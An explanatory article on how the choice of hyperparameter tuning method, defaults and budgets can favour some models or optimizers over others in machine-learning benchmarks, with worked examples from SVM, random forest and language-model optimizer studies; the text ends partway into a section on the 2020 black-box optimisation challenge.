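# How the choice of tuning method can favour some models over others in machine-learning comparison studies

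## What is a tuning method, and what does a comparison study measure?

A machine-learning comparison study trains several models on the same data sets and ranks them by how well they predict new examples. Nearly every model has settings that someone must choose before training starts, and a poor choice can lower a good model's ranking. Researchers usually leave the choice to an automatic search, called the tuning method or tuning procedure, which tries several settings and keeps those that worked best. A tuning method may work better for one model than for another. *A systematic study comparing hyperparameter optimization engines on tabular data* (Kégl, 2023) found that some search programs seem to specialise in certain models.

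### Models and their hyperparameters

In a comparison study, a model is a learning algorithm, such as a random forest or a neural network, before anyone has fixed its settings, which are called hyperparameters. The model's parameters are the numbers that training works out from the data. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes hyperparameters as an input of the learning algorithm and parameters as an output. In a neural network, the connection weights are parameters, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction during training, is a hyperparameter. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameter values.

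A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree takes an example through a series of yes-or-no questions (is this applicant's income above 30,000?) to an end point, called a leaf, that gives a prediction. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, and the forest's prediction is the majority vote. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Yang and Shami, 2020) lists the number of trees and the maximum number of leaves per tree among the hyperparameters to tune. A tree with two leaves contains only one question and will miss most patterns, while a tree with a thousand leaves, trained on a few thousand examples, can come close to memorising them. Adding trees makes the vote more stable but training slower. Kégl tried nine limits on the leaves, from 2 to 1,000, and seven forest sizes, from 10 to 1,000 trees, for a total of 63 configurations.

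Training a support vector machine (SVM) means finding a boundary between two classes of examples with a wide margin on both sides, ideally containing no examples. The hyperparameter C sets the penalty for misclassifying training examples. A higher C gives a narrower margin and a more complex boundary that puts more of the training examples on the correct side. The other hyperparameter, gamma, belongs to the kernel, the function that measures how similar two examples are. A higher gamma shortens the distance over which each training example has influence.

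*RBF SVM parameters*, a worked example from the makers of the Python library scikit-learn, shows that C and gamma interact. If gamma is too large, each example influences only its immediate surroundings, and no value of C will prevent the SVM from memorising the training data. If gamma is very small, the boundary is almost straight. The good configurations lie along a diagonal, where a lower gamma goes with a higher C, so tuning only one of them is risky. Kégl's grid for the SVM had 110 configurations, combining eleven values of C, from 0.03125 to 32,768, with ten of gamma, from about 0.00003 to 8. Each value was four times the one before it.

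### One tuning run, step by step

A tuning run needs three separate sets of examples: training data to fit the model, validation data to compare configurations, and test data to score the winning configuration. The steps below follow an SVM through one run, using the set sizes that Kégl used.

1. The tuning engine, which is the program that decides what to try next, proposes a configuration, say C = 8 and gamma = 0.125.
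2. The training program fits an SVM with those values to 4,500 training examples.
3. The fitted SVM predicts 500 validation examples. The engine receives the resulting score and adds it, with the configuration, to its history. This completes one trial.
4. The loop returns to step 1 and continues until it has used up the tuning budget. Kégl allowed the SVM about 10, 20 or 30 trials.
5. The procedure keeps the configuration with the best validation score.
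6. The SVM with that configuration predicts the test examples, and the study reports this last score.

Kégl's score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. His test sets held between about 40,000 and 995,000 examples, enough to make the test score very precise. The validation score is computed from far fewer examples, so it is much noisier. Many studies reduce this noise by cross-validation, which repeats steps 2 and 3 on several splits into training and validation data and averages the scores. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes a common extra step between 5 and 6, in which the researcher merges the training and validation data and refits the winning configuration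 on the combined set.

Tuning must not use the test data, because choosing the best of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. Bischl and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and guesses between two equally common classes. Its true error rate is one half whatever its hyperparameters, but the best validation score still tends to improve as more trials are run. With 500 validation examples and 100 trials, the best trial would typically get about 56 per cent right, then only about 50 per cent on fresh test data. Luck can also lead to a worse choice among configurations that do differ in quality. In one of Kégl's experiments, a search through the entire grid ended with a worse test score than a random search through a small part of it.

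### How engines choose the next configuration

Grid search is the simplest engine. The researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter, and the engine tries every combination. The result is easy to reproduce, but the number of configurations, and with it the computing time, multiplies with each added hyperparameter. When Kégl added a third hyperparameter to the random forest, with only four values, the grid grew from 63 configurations to 252. Grid search is therefore practical mainly for models with two or three hyperparameters that matter.

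Random search draws each configuration from the search space independently, without using past scores. The search space is the set of configurations that tuning may try, together with the probabilities or the grid from which the engine draws them. Bischl and colleagues call random search a surprisingly strong baseline and explain why with an example in which a model has two hyperparameters but only one affects the score. A three-by-three grid tests only three values of that hyperparameter in nine trials, whereas nine random draws test nine. A researcher can also stop a random search at any point or extend it later. The benchmark in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) used random search, with about 400 trials per data set for each model, always starting from the model's default configuration.

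Bayesian optimisation is a family of engines that learn from finished trials. The engine first tries a few configurations, often chosen at random. It then fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the validation score of any configuration and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A common surrogate is the Gaussian process, which in its usual form assumes that neighbouring configurations have similar scores. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a single measure of how worthwhile a trial would be. The engine tries the configuration with the highest value, updates the surrogate with the result and repeats the process.

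A popular acquisition function is expected improvement. For a configuration λ with unknown score s(λ), and a best score so far of s_best, it is

EI(λ) = E[ max( s(λ) − s_best, 0 ) ],

the average amount by which the new score would beat the old best, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Say the best AUC so far is 0.85. The surrogate puts one candidate at 0.84, give or take 0.005, and another at 0.82, give or take 0.04. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 0.00004 for the first candidate and about 0.005 for the second. The engine tries the second, although its predicted score is lower, because there is a real chance of a large gain. How well this works depends on how well the surrogate describes the model under tuning. Some engines do without a surrogate altogether and instead make small changes to the best configurations found so far.

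### The four parts of a tuning procedure

A tuning procedure consists of a search algorithm, a search space, a budget and a selection rule, each of which can affect models differently.

How well an engine tunes a model depends on whether the engine's search method suits the way the model's score varies with its hyperparameters. An engine designed for smooth changes will do better on a model whose score changes smoothly.

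Someone has to draw up a separate search space for each kind of model, since a random forest, for example, has no gamma. Bischl and colleagues warn that a space that is too small may contain no really good configuration, and that in one that is too large the engine may fail to find the good region in the trials it has. The spacing of the values matters too. In a model that classifies an example by its nearest neighbours, going from 2 neighbours to 3 changes far more than going from 102 to 103, so an evenly spaced range would waste most of its trials.

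The same budget can also allow a more thorough search for one model than for another. Ten distinct trials cover 16 per cent of Kégl's two-hyperparameter grid for the random forest but 9 per cent of his grid for the SVM. If the study sets the budget in hours, a model that trains quickly gets more trials than a slow one.

The selection rule determines which configuration is evaluated on the test data. Usually it is the one with the highest validation score. For Bayesian optimisation, Bischl and colleagues describe the alternative of choosing the configuration with the best score predicted by the surrogate model, which somewhat reduces the effect of chance in single scores. The rule probably matters most for models whose validation scores are noisy compared with the real differences between their configurations.

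### What the reported score belongs to

All of this goes into the number that a study prints beside a model's name. A fuller way to write that number is

S(model, procedure, data set),

the test score of the model after the procedure has picked its configuration using the training and validation data. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, build the same idea into their formal description of a benchmark, where the complete learning pipeline includes the tuning and the score belongs to the whole pipeline. They also treat the score as a random quantity. When they repeated the tuning of neural networks 20 times, with 200 trials each time and everything outside the tuning held fixed, the results varied on average about as much as they do when only the networks' random starting weights change.

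A comparison study reports a ranking of models, but it has measured each model together with the procedure used to tune it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) makes this argument about training algorithms, the methods that adjust a network's weights. Most of them leave some hyperparameters unspecified, and an experiment can only compare specific instances, so the tuning protocol and its search space should count as part of each algorithm's definition. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) similarly describes the common practice, in which researchers produce many versions of approach A and of approach B, pick the best of each on validation data, and compare their test scores. If one selected version wins, that is weaker evidence about the two approaches than it appears to be.

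Still, imperfect tuning does not have to spoil a ranking. Let R(model, data set) be the score that some thorough reference search would reach, for instance a search of the full grid. The tuning shortfall T is the difference between that score and the one the model actually got, T = R − S. For two models A and B with the same procedure and data set,

S(A) − S(B) = [R(A) − R(B)] − [T(A) − T(B)].

If the shortfalls are equal, they cancel, and the measured gap is the same as the gap under the reference search. Raschka makes the general point with three classifiers whose accuracies are 75, 70 and 65 per cent. If all three are underestimated by ten points, their scores are 65, 60 and 55, and their order is unchanged. But if the first is underestimated by ten points and the second by only two, the second leads by 68 to 65. A winner inversion is a reversal of this kind caused by a change of tuning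 procedure. A ranking therefore needs equal shortfalls, and giving both models the same procedure does not guarantee them.

Researchers often discuss this under the name of fairness. *PyHopper* (2022), a paper on a tuning program, calls a comparison fair if no method has an unfair advantage, and gives the example of an unfair search that finds the best hyperparameters for one method and poor ones for another. In machine learning, fairness can also refer to how a model treats people, such as whether a lending model wrongly turns down women more often than men. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, mention this kind, called algorithmic fairness, as a property that tuning can aim for alongside accuracy. A ranking of models concerns fairness between competitors, so a lending model could win a comparison in which every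 competitor was tuned equally well and still discriminate against women.

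## Why do studies give every model the same tuning procedure?

Studies give every model the same tuning procedure in response to two older practices. Some researchers skipped tuning and ran each model with its software's default settings. Others tuned their own new method carefully but only lightly tuned the established methods they compared it with. Both practices can leave the models with very different tuning shortfalls, and both have produced rankings that did not hold when someone repeated the comparison more carefully.

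### Comparing models at their default settings

Machine-learning software supplies a default value for nearly every hyperparameter, so a researcher can run a model without tuning it. This saves computing time and looks fair, but *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation* (Bagnall and Cawley, 2018) shows how misleading it can be. The paper uses Weka, a popular software package, to compare two versions of the SVM on 121 data sets. One has a linear kernel and can draw only straight boundaries. The other has an RBF kernel, which has the gamma setting and can also draw curved ones. With suitable settings, an RBF kernel can closely imitate a linear one, so in principle it should do at least as well.

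At Weka's defaults, the linear version won on 101 data sets, tied on 8 and lost on 12. Its average lead was more than 12 percentage points of accuracy. Bagnall and Cawley then tuned both versions by grid search, and the RBF version won on 77 data sets, with an average lead of 2.8 points. Tuning had added 1.8 points to the linear version and 16.5 to the RBF version. These figures fit the shortfall formula. The linear version was really 2.8 points behind, but the defaults cost it only 1.8 points and cost its rival 16.5, so its measured lead was

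−2.8 − (1.8 − 16.5) = 11.9 points,

which matches the observed lead apart from rounding. The tuned comparison was not perfectly equal either, since the RBF grid had 625 configurations and the linear grid 25. But the linear version had only C to tune, and 25 values cover C fairly closely.

A poor default can also lead researchers to overlook a good model for years. Rotation forest, like random forest, is a collection of decision trees, but each tree uses new variables computed from combinations of the original ones. Its inventors recommended 10 trees, which became the default, and it came only 15th in an earlier comparison of 179 classifiers. When Bagnall and Cawley tuned the number of trees, rotation forest beat the tuned SVM on 75 data sets and lost on 35. Its average lead was only 1.2 points, but that is a strong result for a method few researchers were using.

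In the same earlier comparison, two implementations of the random forest ranked 5th and 25th. Their only apparent difference was the default number of input variables that the trees choose from. When Bagnall and Cawley gave the weaker implementation the stronger one's value, the two no longer differed significantly. They also found that logistic regression, a simple method about sixty years old, beat the RBF version of the SVM and matched the random forest when all three ran at Weka's defaults. After tuning, both of the newer methods were clearly better than logistic regression. A reader who saw only the results at default settings might have concluded that decades of research had achieved very little.

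### Tunability

Defaults distort a ranking because some models gain much more from tuning than others. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, gave this property its name and a definition. For one model on one data set,

tunability = best score of any configuration − score of the default configuration,

and the model's overall tunability is the average over many data sets. In other words, it is the tuning shortfall of a study that does no tuning, measured against a perfect search.

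Nobody can try every configuration, so Probst and colleagues estimated the best score. They collected about 2.5 million trials of six models on 38 data sets, with randomly drawn configurations. From these trials they built a surrogate to predict AUC for each model on each data set, then drew 100,000 new configurations and took the one with the best predicted AUC. They compared it with two kinds of default, the one in the software package and a better one chosen because it did well on average across other data sets.

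| Model | Average AUC gain over the package default | Average AUC gain over the better default |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (a linear model that penalises large weights) | 0.069 | 0.037 |
| SVM | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Gradient boosting (trees added one by one to correct earlier errors) | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| Decision tree | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Random forest | 0.010 | 0.007 |

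At package defaults, the random forest's AUC is 0.010 below its tuned value and the SVM's is 0.056 below, which gives the random forest an advantage of 0.046. An SVM that would win by 0.03 with both models tuned would therefore lose by 0.016. Better defaults help some models more than others. They cut the random forest's advantage over gradient boosting from 0.033 to 0.010, but its advantage over the SVM only from 0.046 to 0.041. This is probably because the SVM's best gamma ranged from about 0.003 to 18 across most of the data sets, so no single default could suit them all. The best number of trees in the random forest also varied widely, from about 200 to 1,700, but tuning it raised the AUC by only 0.001 on average.

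*To tune or not to tune?* (2021) reports a similar order from tests of 500 configurations of each model on each of 200 data sets. SVMs and gradient boosting were among the most tunable models, and decision trees and random forests were the least tunable.

*High Per Parameter* (Sipper, 2022), the largest of these experiments, had more mixed results. It compared 50 trials of Bayesian optimisation with 50 runs at the defaults, using 26 algorithms and 250 data sets. The median gain in accuracy was zero for eight of the 13 classifiers and at most 2 per cent for the rest, so the defaults did little harm on a typical data set. However, the classifiers did not include an SVM with an RBF kernel, the model whose defaults had done so much damage in Weka. Three of the 13 methods that predict a number instead of a class had median gains of 25 per cent or more.

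Sipper also found data sets on which the defaults failed badly. These few cases affected the averages so much that the random forest came top of his ranking of classifiers by expected gain from tuning, although its median gain was zero. A study that uses defaults may therefore be accurate for most of its data sets and still get the average ranking wrong, and there is no way to tell without tuning.

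### Tuning some methods harder than others

Tuning every method solves the problem only if the researcher tunes them all equally well. A paper that introduces a new method normally compares it with older ones, called baselines, and the inventors usually run the baselines themselves. They know their own method best and have a reason to keep improving it.

*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) examined how this had affected research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. A popular test was to predict the ratings users had given films in the MovieLens 10M collection. The score is the root mean square error, a measure of the typical distance between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better. Over five years, a series of new methods had beaten an old one called matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each film a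 list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match.

Rendle and colleagues reran the old method, matrix factorisation, with a careful set-up. Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for its Bayesian version, but the rerun gave 0.7633, slightly better than the best new method's 0.7634. Another version, which had been published under two names with errors of 0.8256 and 0.803, reached 0.7720. The error fell to 0.7485 when they added information about viewing times and about which films each user had rated, using techniques known for about a decade. On this data set, five years of apparent progress had come from comparisons with badly run baselines. The results don't show that matrix factorisation is the best method, since, as Rendle and colleagues acknowledge, the newer ones might also improve with more careful tuning.

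The usual safeguards had not prevented this. Many of the papers reported standard deviations and statistically significant improvements. But a standard deviation measures how much the score varies when a researcher repeats the same set-up, not whether the set-up was good. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian version, while a better set-up improved its error by 0.056. Searching for good hyperparameters is also common practice in the field, but Rendle and colleagues suspect that the search spaces were often incomplete and left out some important choices, such as how to initialise the model or when to stop training. Someone with long experience of a method makes these choices almost without thinking, but a newcomer may not know that they matter.

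They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009. The contest rewarded a low error however entrants achieved it, so many teams kept working on plain matrix factorisation. Its error on one set of ratings fell from 0.93 to 0.9156, in a contest where 0.01 counted as a large difference. Academic journals and conferences rarely consider a better result from an old method worth publishing.

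### The optimizers that train language models

The same problem has appeared in the training of large language models, where it matters more because each training run is so expensive. Studies there compare training algorithms, usually called optimizers, instead of models. AdamW, the established choice, adjusts the size of each weight's step according to how that weight's past corrections have varied. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP work on whole matrices of weights at once.

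*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) lists ten recent optimizers whose inventors claimed they beat AdamW. The claimed speedup was 2 for eight of them, 3 for one and 1.4 for another. A speedup of 2 means that AdamW needs twice as much training text to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the next piece of text.

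To check such claims, Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on networks with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They trained networks of each size on one to eight times the usually recommended amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. They tuned the optimizers in three phases.

1. For six combinations of network size and text length, they tuned every hyperparameter of every optimizer. They changed one at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing helped.
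2. For six more combinations, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with size or length.
3. From these results they fitted a formula that predicts the best values for larger networks, and used it for the networks with 1.2 billion weights.

To calculate another optimizer's speedup over AdamW, the researchers fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as the number of training tokens grew. If the other optimizer reached loss L with D tokens, they used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to reach L, then divided that number by D.

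After this tuning, no optimizer had a speedup above about 1.4. The best ones, all matrix-based, averaged about 1.3 on the networks with up to 520 million weights, but reached only about 1.1 on the largest network. Much of the difference from the original claims came from how AdamW had been tuned. Several earlier papers had taken its settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On a network with 100 million weights, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast just by tuning the learning rate in that recipe. A new optimizer could therefore show a speedup of 2 against this baseline without being any better than well-tuned AdamW. The results for SOAP support this explanation. Its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured, between 1.2 and 1.3.

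The figure of 1.1 for the largest network is less certain. After the longest training runs, the loss was 2.748 with Muon and 2.752 with AdamW, a gap hardly larger than the 0.003 that counted as negligible during tuning. The optimizers were also tuned less evenly at this size. To test their formula, Wen and colleagues tried 20 configurations of AdamW on the shortest run, but only two of Muon and one of SOAP.

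In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that the advantage shrinks as networks grow. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a small network, then worked out mathematically how its learning rate should change with network size. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 on networks of up to 1.4 billion weights. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup on the largest network fell below 1.1. They also point out that such comparisons are very sensitive, because loss falls so slowly as computation increases that a 2 per cent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent difference in the estimated computation.

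The two studies differ in other ways, including how much text they processed at each step, so the scaling rules may not explain the whole disagreement. More recently, *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon over most of the training lengths tested. It seems fairly safe to conclude that Muon has a real advantage and that many claims of a twofold advantage rested on weak baselines. It is still unclear how large the advantage is for big networks.

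### Two careful benchmarks with different winners

At about the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) studied the same question in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 networks with between 124 and 720 million weights, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. AdEMAMix and MARS, two optimizers that modify AdamW without working on whole matrices, performed best on the networks with 720 million weights. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, but in their study Muon and SOAP beat MARS.

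Wen and colleagues offer two explanations. On the small networks, Semenov and colleagues used small batches, so the optimizer saw less text before each update. This makes the updates noisier, and MARS is designed to reduce noise. On the large networks, the two studies used more similar batch sizes but tuned differently. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller networks. Wen and colleagues searched more widely on networks of a similar size and generally found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. For Muon, they also tuned one learning rate for its matrices and another for the weights it leaves to AdamW.

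Semenov and colleagues had also reduced computing time by tuning each optimizer for one training length and reusing the settings for longer runs. When they retuned the optimizers for a long run on their smallest network, SOAP and a variant of Muon came closer to AdEMAMix. Two research groups that both took tuning seriously could therefore disagree about which optimizer was best, partly because they had limited the computation spent on tuning in different ways. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of the field, lists differences in tuning effort as one reason readers often cannot tell a better optimizer from a better-tuned baseline.

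### Why identical settings are not equal treatment

The same learning rate or weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step) can have different effects in different optimizers, so giving them all the same values, as many researchers have done, may not be fair. AdamW makes smaller steps where the corrections to a weight keep changing direction. Lion uses only the direction of the averaged correction, so every weight moves by the full learning rate. Lion therefore often needs a lower learning rate.

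This in turn affects weight decay, because the shrinkage per step is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each weight shrinks by 0.01 per cent per step. If another optimizer needs a learning rate one-fifth as large, its weight decay must be 0.5 to give the same shrinkage. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Kron, another new optimizer, beat AdamW only when its weight decay was about 0.5.

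The differences in learning rate can be even larger. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tuned AdamW and Muon separately on two language tasks and two image tasks. The best learning rate for Muon's matrices was 0.01 on all four tasks, while AdamW's was 0.001 on one and 0.0003 on the other three. A researcher who copied AdamW's value would have run Muon at a tenth to a thirtieth of its best learning rate.

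Copied settings can therefore harm the new method as well as the old one. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaced AdamW with Muon in an existing image-recognition program and kept the learning rates that the program's developers had tuned for AdamW. The paper describes its results as a lower bound on what Muon can do. That is a reasonable way to report a win for Muon, but if Muon had lost, the experiment would have shown little.

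Some researchers convert the settings instead of copying them. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a rule that converts a learning rate from one optimizer to another by making their average updates equally large, which avoids much of the tuning. Qiu and colleagues argue that for Muon this kind of rule becomes wrong as networks get wider, which could make comparisons that rely on it unfair.

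### One automatic procedure with a fixed budget

Researchers can instead let a program do the tuning. Before seeing any results, they choose a tuning engine, a search space for each model and a budget, and the program applies the same procedure to every model. The tabular benchmark that tuned every model by random search did this. The researchers then can't spend an extra week tuning a favourite model or stop tuning a rival as soon as it has lost. Others can see how much tuning each model received and repeat it. Models that need a lot of tuning also get some, unlike in a comparison at default settings.

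Giving every model the same tuning procedure removes much of the experimenter's discretion, but not all of it. The experimenter still has to choose the search spaces, and may choose a better one for a model they know well. Some choices also never enter the search, as Rendle and colleagues point out.

An equal tuning budget can still leave one method further from its best result than another. Akhtar and colleagues gave AdamW and Muon 23 configurations each. They calculated that a single configuration picked at random from the 23 would, on average, have done 7.5 per cent worse than the best one for AdamW and 13.7 per cent worse for Muon. They note that equal numbers of configurations do not mean equal coverage of the two search spaces.

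The search method may also skew a comparison, even if the researchers have no favourite model, because it may find good settings more easily for one model than for another. Bagnall and Cawley deliberately tuned their classifiers with a plain grid because they feared that a cleverer search method might leave them "assessing the regularity of the parameter space" instead of the ability of the classifier.

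## How can the same tuning engine help one model more than another?

An engine that learns from finished trials saves time by relying on some regularity in the scores, for example that similar configurations do about equally well. Not every model's scores have this regularity, which is why Bagnall and Cawley preferred a plain grid. Bergstra, Yamins and Cox (2012), in *Making a Science of Model Search*, went further and called the question of how good a model is on a data set "ill-posed". In their view, we can sensibly ask only how good a configuration a particular search will typically find in a given time.

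### How the engine enters the measured gap

The tuning shortfall T depends on the engine as well as the model. With e for the engine, the earlier formula for the measured gap between models A and B becomes

S(A, e) − S(B, e) = [R(A) − R(B)] − [T(A, e) − T(B, e)],

where R is still the score under the reference search. Suppose the reference search gives A an AUC of 0.860 and B an AUC of 0.857. Three engines might then produce these results:

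| Engine | Shortfall of A | Shortfall of B | Score of A | Score of B | Measured lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.859 | 0.853 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.855 | 0.856 | −0.001 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.854 | 0.851 | 0.003 |

Engine 1 has the smallest average shortfall, but it makes A's lead over B look twice as large as it is. With engine 2, B appears to win. Engine 3 tunes both models worse than the other two engines do, but the shortfall is the same for both, so the measured lead is correct.

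Subtracting the gap under engine 1 from the gap under engine 2 removes the reference scores:

change in A's lead = [T(A, 1) − T(B, 1)] − [T(A, 2) − T(B, 2)] = −0.003 − 0.004 = −0.007.

Researchers can measure how much changing the tuning engine affects a comparison without knowing what a thorough search would find. They need the results of a thorough search only to judge which engine came closer to the right answer.

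A shortfall can also be negative, because the reference search may overfit the validation data, as the full grid did in one of Kégl's experiments. He scores engines on a scale where random search is 0 and the full grid is 100, and notes that an engine can score above 100 when the grid overfits.

The size of a shortfall depends partly on the model's tunability, which is low for a random forest and high for an SVM. The rest depends on how well the engine's method suits the model's response surface, which is how the validation score changes with the hyperparameters.

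### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts the score of an untried configuration from the scores of similar ones. Its kernel turns the distance d between two configurations into a similarity k between 0 and 1. One common kernel is

k = exp(−d² / (2ℓ²)),

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Say scores average 0.80, with a typical spread of 0.05, and a single finished trial scored 0.86. Half a length scale away, k is 0.88, so the prediction is 0.80 + 0.88 × 0.06 = 0.853, give or take 0.024. Two length scales away, k is only 0.14. The prediction there falls back to 0.808 and the uncertainty rises to almost the full 0.05.

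The usual version assumes stationarity, meaning that the similarity between two configurations depends only on the distance between them, so the same length scale applies across a hyperparameter's whole range. It also assumes that the scores are equally noisy everywhere. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, notes that real experiments often violate both assumptions, for instance when a system's behaviour changes abruptly.

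An SVM's score could well violate stationarity, because it may change sharply near the diagonal band of good C and gamma values but hardly at all where gamma is so large that no C helps. A long length scale would smooth over the band. With a short one, each trial would provide information only about its immediate neighbours, and the search would become almost random.

Cowen-Rivers, Lyu and colleagues (2020) tested the two assumptions in *HEBO* on 108 tuning tasks, which combined nine models, six data sets and two performance measures per data set. To check whether the noise was even, they trained and scored 50 configurations ten times each. One statistical test found uneven noise in 72 of the tasks, and another found it in 73. To check stationarity, they stretched and compressed the hyperparameter scales so that the scores changed more evenly along them. This improved the Gaussian process's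 fit on 106 tasks, and the improvement was significant on 79 of those.

They also transformed the scores to even out the noise, which improved the fit on 70 tasks but worsened it on 38. Their engine, HEBO, includes both corrections and tuned better than the existing engines they tested. The experiment shows that the standard assumptions often fail in tuning and that these failures affect performance, but it doesn't show how the effect differs from model to model.

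Kégl found that a plain Gaussian-process engine did very well on forest-type models and very badly on SVMs and neural networks. The forests may have smoother response surfaces, which would explain this. Another possible explanation is that he ran every engine with its default settings, which may have suited some models better than others.

### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) looks for hyperparameter values that are common among the best trials and rare among the others, rather than predicting scores. Bergstra and colleagues describe one version of it.

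1. The engine tries 50 random configurations.
2. It divides the finished trials into a small group of the best and a large group of the rest. After 400 trials, for example, the best group contains five.
3. For each hyperparameter separately, it fits one curve to the values in the best group and another to the values in the rest. The height of each curve shows how common a value is in that group.
4. It picks the value where the first curve is highest relative to the second, and tries the configuration made up of these values.

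If a learning rate near 0.01 is four times as common in the best group as in the rest, the ratio there is 4. TPE uses the scores only to divide trials into groups, so a very bad trial counts no more than a mediocre one. This should make TPE less sensitive than a Gaussian process to sudden drops in the score.

Because TPE treats each hyperparameter separately, it can miss interactions between them. Suppose an SVM's best trials include some with a high C and a low gamma, and others with a low C and a high gamma. High and low values then look good for both hyperparameters, so the engine may combine a high C with a high gamma, which is a poor configuration. Some newer versions of TPE avoid this by modelling the hyperparameters jointly.

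TPE is well suited to conditional hyperparameters, which matter only when another hyperparameter takes certain values. The size of a neural network's third layer, for instance, matters only if the network has at least three layers. Bergstra and colleagues tuned image-recognition programs with more than 200 hyperparameters, many of them mutually exclusive. On a face-matching task, TPE reached a validation error of 16.2 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for a random search of 2,000 trials. It had overtaken the random search within 200 trials.

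A standard Gaussian process needs the same list of hyperparameters for every configuration. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) met this requirement by including every hyperparameter in every trial and ignoring the irrelevant ones during training. But two configurations that differ only in an ignored hyperparameter then produce the same model, while the Gaussian process still treats them as different. Categorical hyperparameters cause a similar problem. Coding three types of SVM kernel as 1, 2 and 3 makes the first appear closer to the second than to the third, although the order is arbitrary.

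Configurations that crash are an extreme kind of abrupt change. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 hyperparameters of a small language model. They gave a score of 100 to the many configurations that needed more memory than was available, while working configurations scored about 1 and lower was better. With random search, 56 per cent of trials failed, compared with 36 per cent for SMAC, 16 per cent for CMA-ES and 11 per cent for TPE. SMAC does Bayesian optimisation with a random forest as its surrogate, while CMA-ES draws configurations from a bell-shaped distribution and gradually shifts and reshapes it towards the better ones. The choice of engine probably matters more for a model with many such failures than for one whose configurations nearly all run.

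### Local search

Local search starts from one configuration, tries small changes and keeps those that improve the score. When nothing nearby is better, it can take smaller steps or start again somewhere else. The engine CFO in Kégl's study works this way, with random restarts. Local search relies on small improvements leading towards a good configuration. It can get stuck on a minor peak or wander across a flat region, and if the scores are noisy, one lucky trial can keep it near a poor configuration.

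An experiment with language models shows how much a search method's success depends on the surface it searches. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to find the lowest points of unknown mathematical functions in 50 trials each. All three behaved like greedy local searchers, usually staying close to the best point so far. They beat the search algorithm CMA-ES on an average of 82 out of 100 functions with many low points, but on only 40 out of 100 problems based on physical systems, where good points were isolated.

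The number of variables mattered too. The language models beat CMA-ES on an average of 26 of the 48 standard test problems with two variables, but on only 13 of the 48 with five. Although these problems were mathematical functions rather than the validation scores of real models, they show that a change in the surface alone can make a strong search method perform poorly.

Extra hyperparameters make the search harder for any engine, though probably not equally. A grid of 128 trials can cover about 11 values of each of two hyperparameters, but fewer than two values of each of eight. With eight hyperparameters, a Gaussian process has few finished trials near any new candidate. TPE still has 128 observations of each hyperparameter, but only because it ignores their interactions.

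### The 2020 black-box optimisation challenge

*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the largest public contest between tuning engines, held in 2020 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Teams submitted engines, which the organisers ran on 60 hidden problems, each combining a model, a data set and a measure of error. Each engine had 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of eight. A score of 0 meant doing no better than a single random guess, and 100 meant finding the best known configuration every time.

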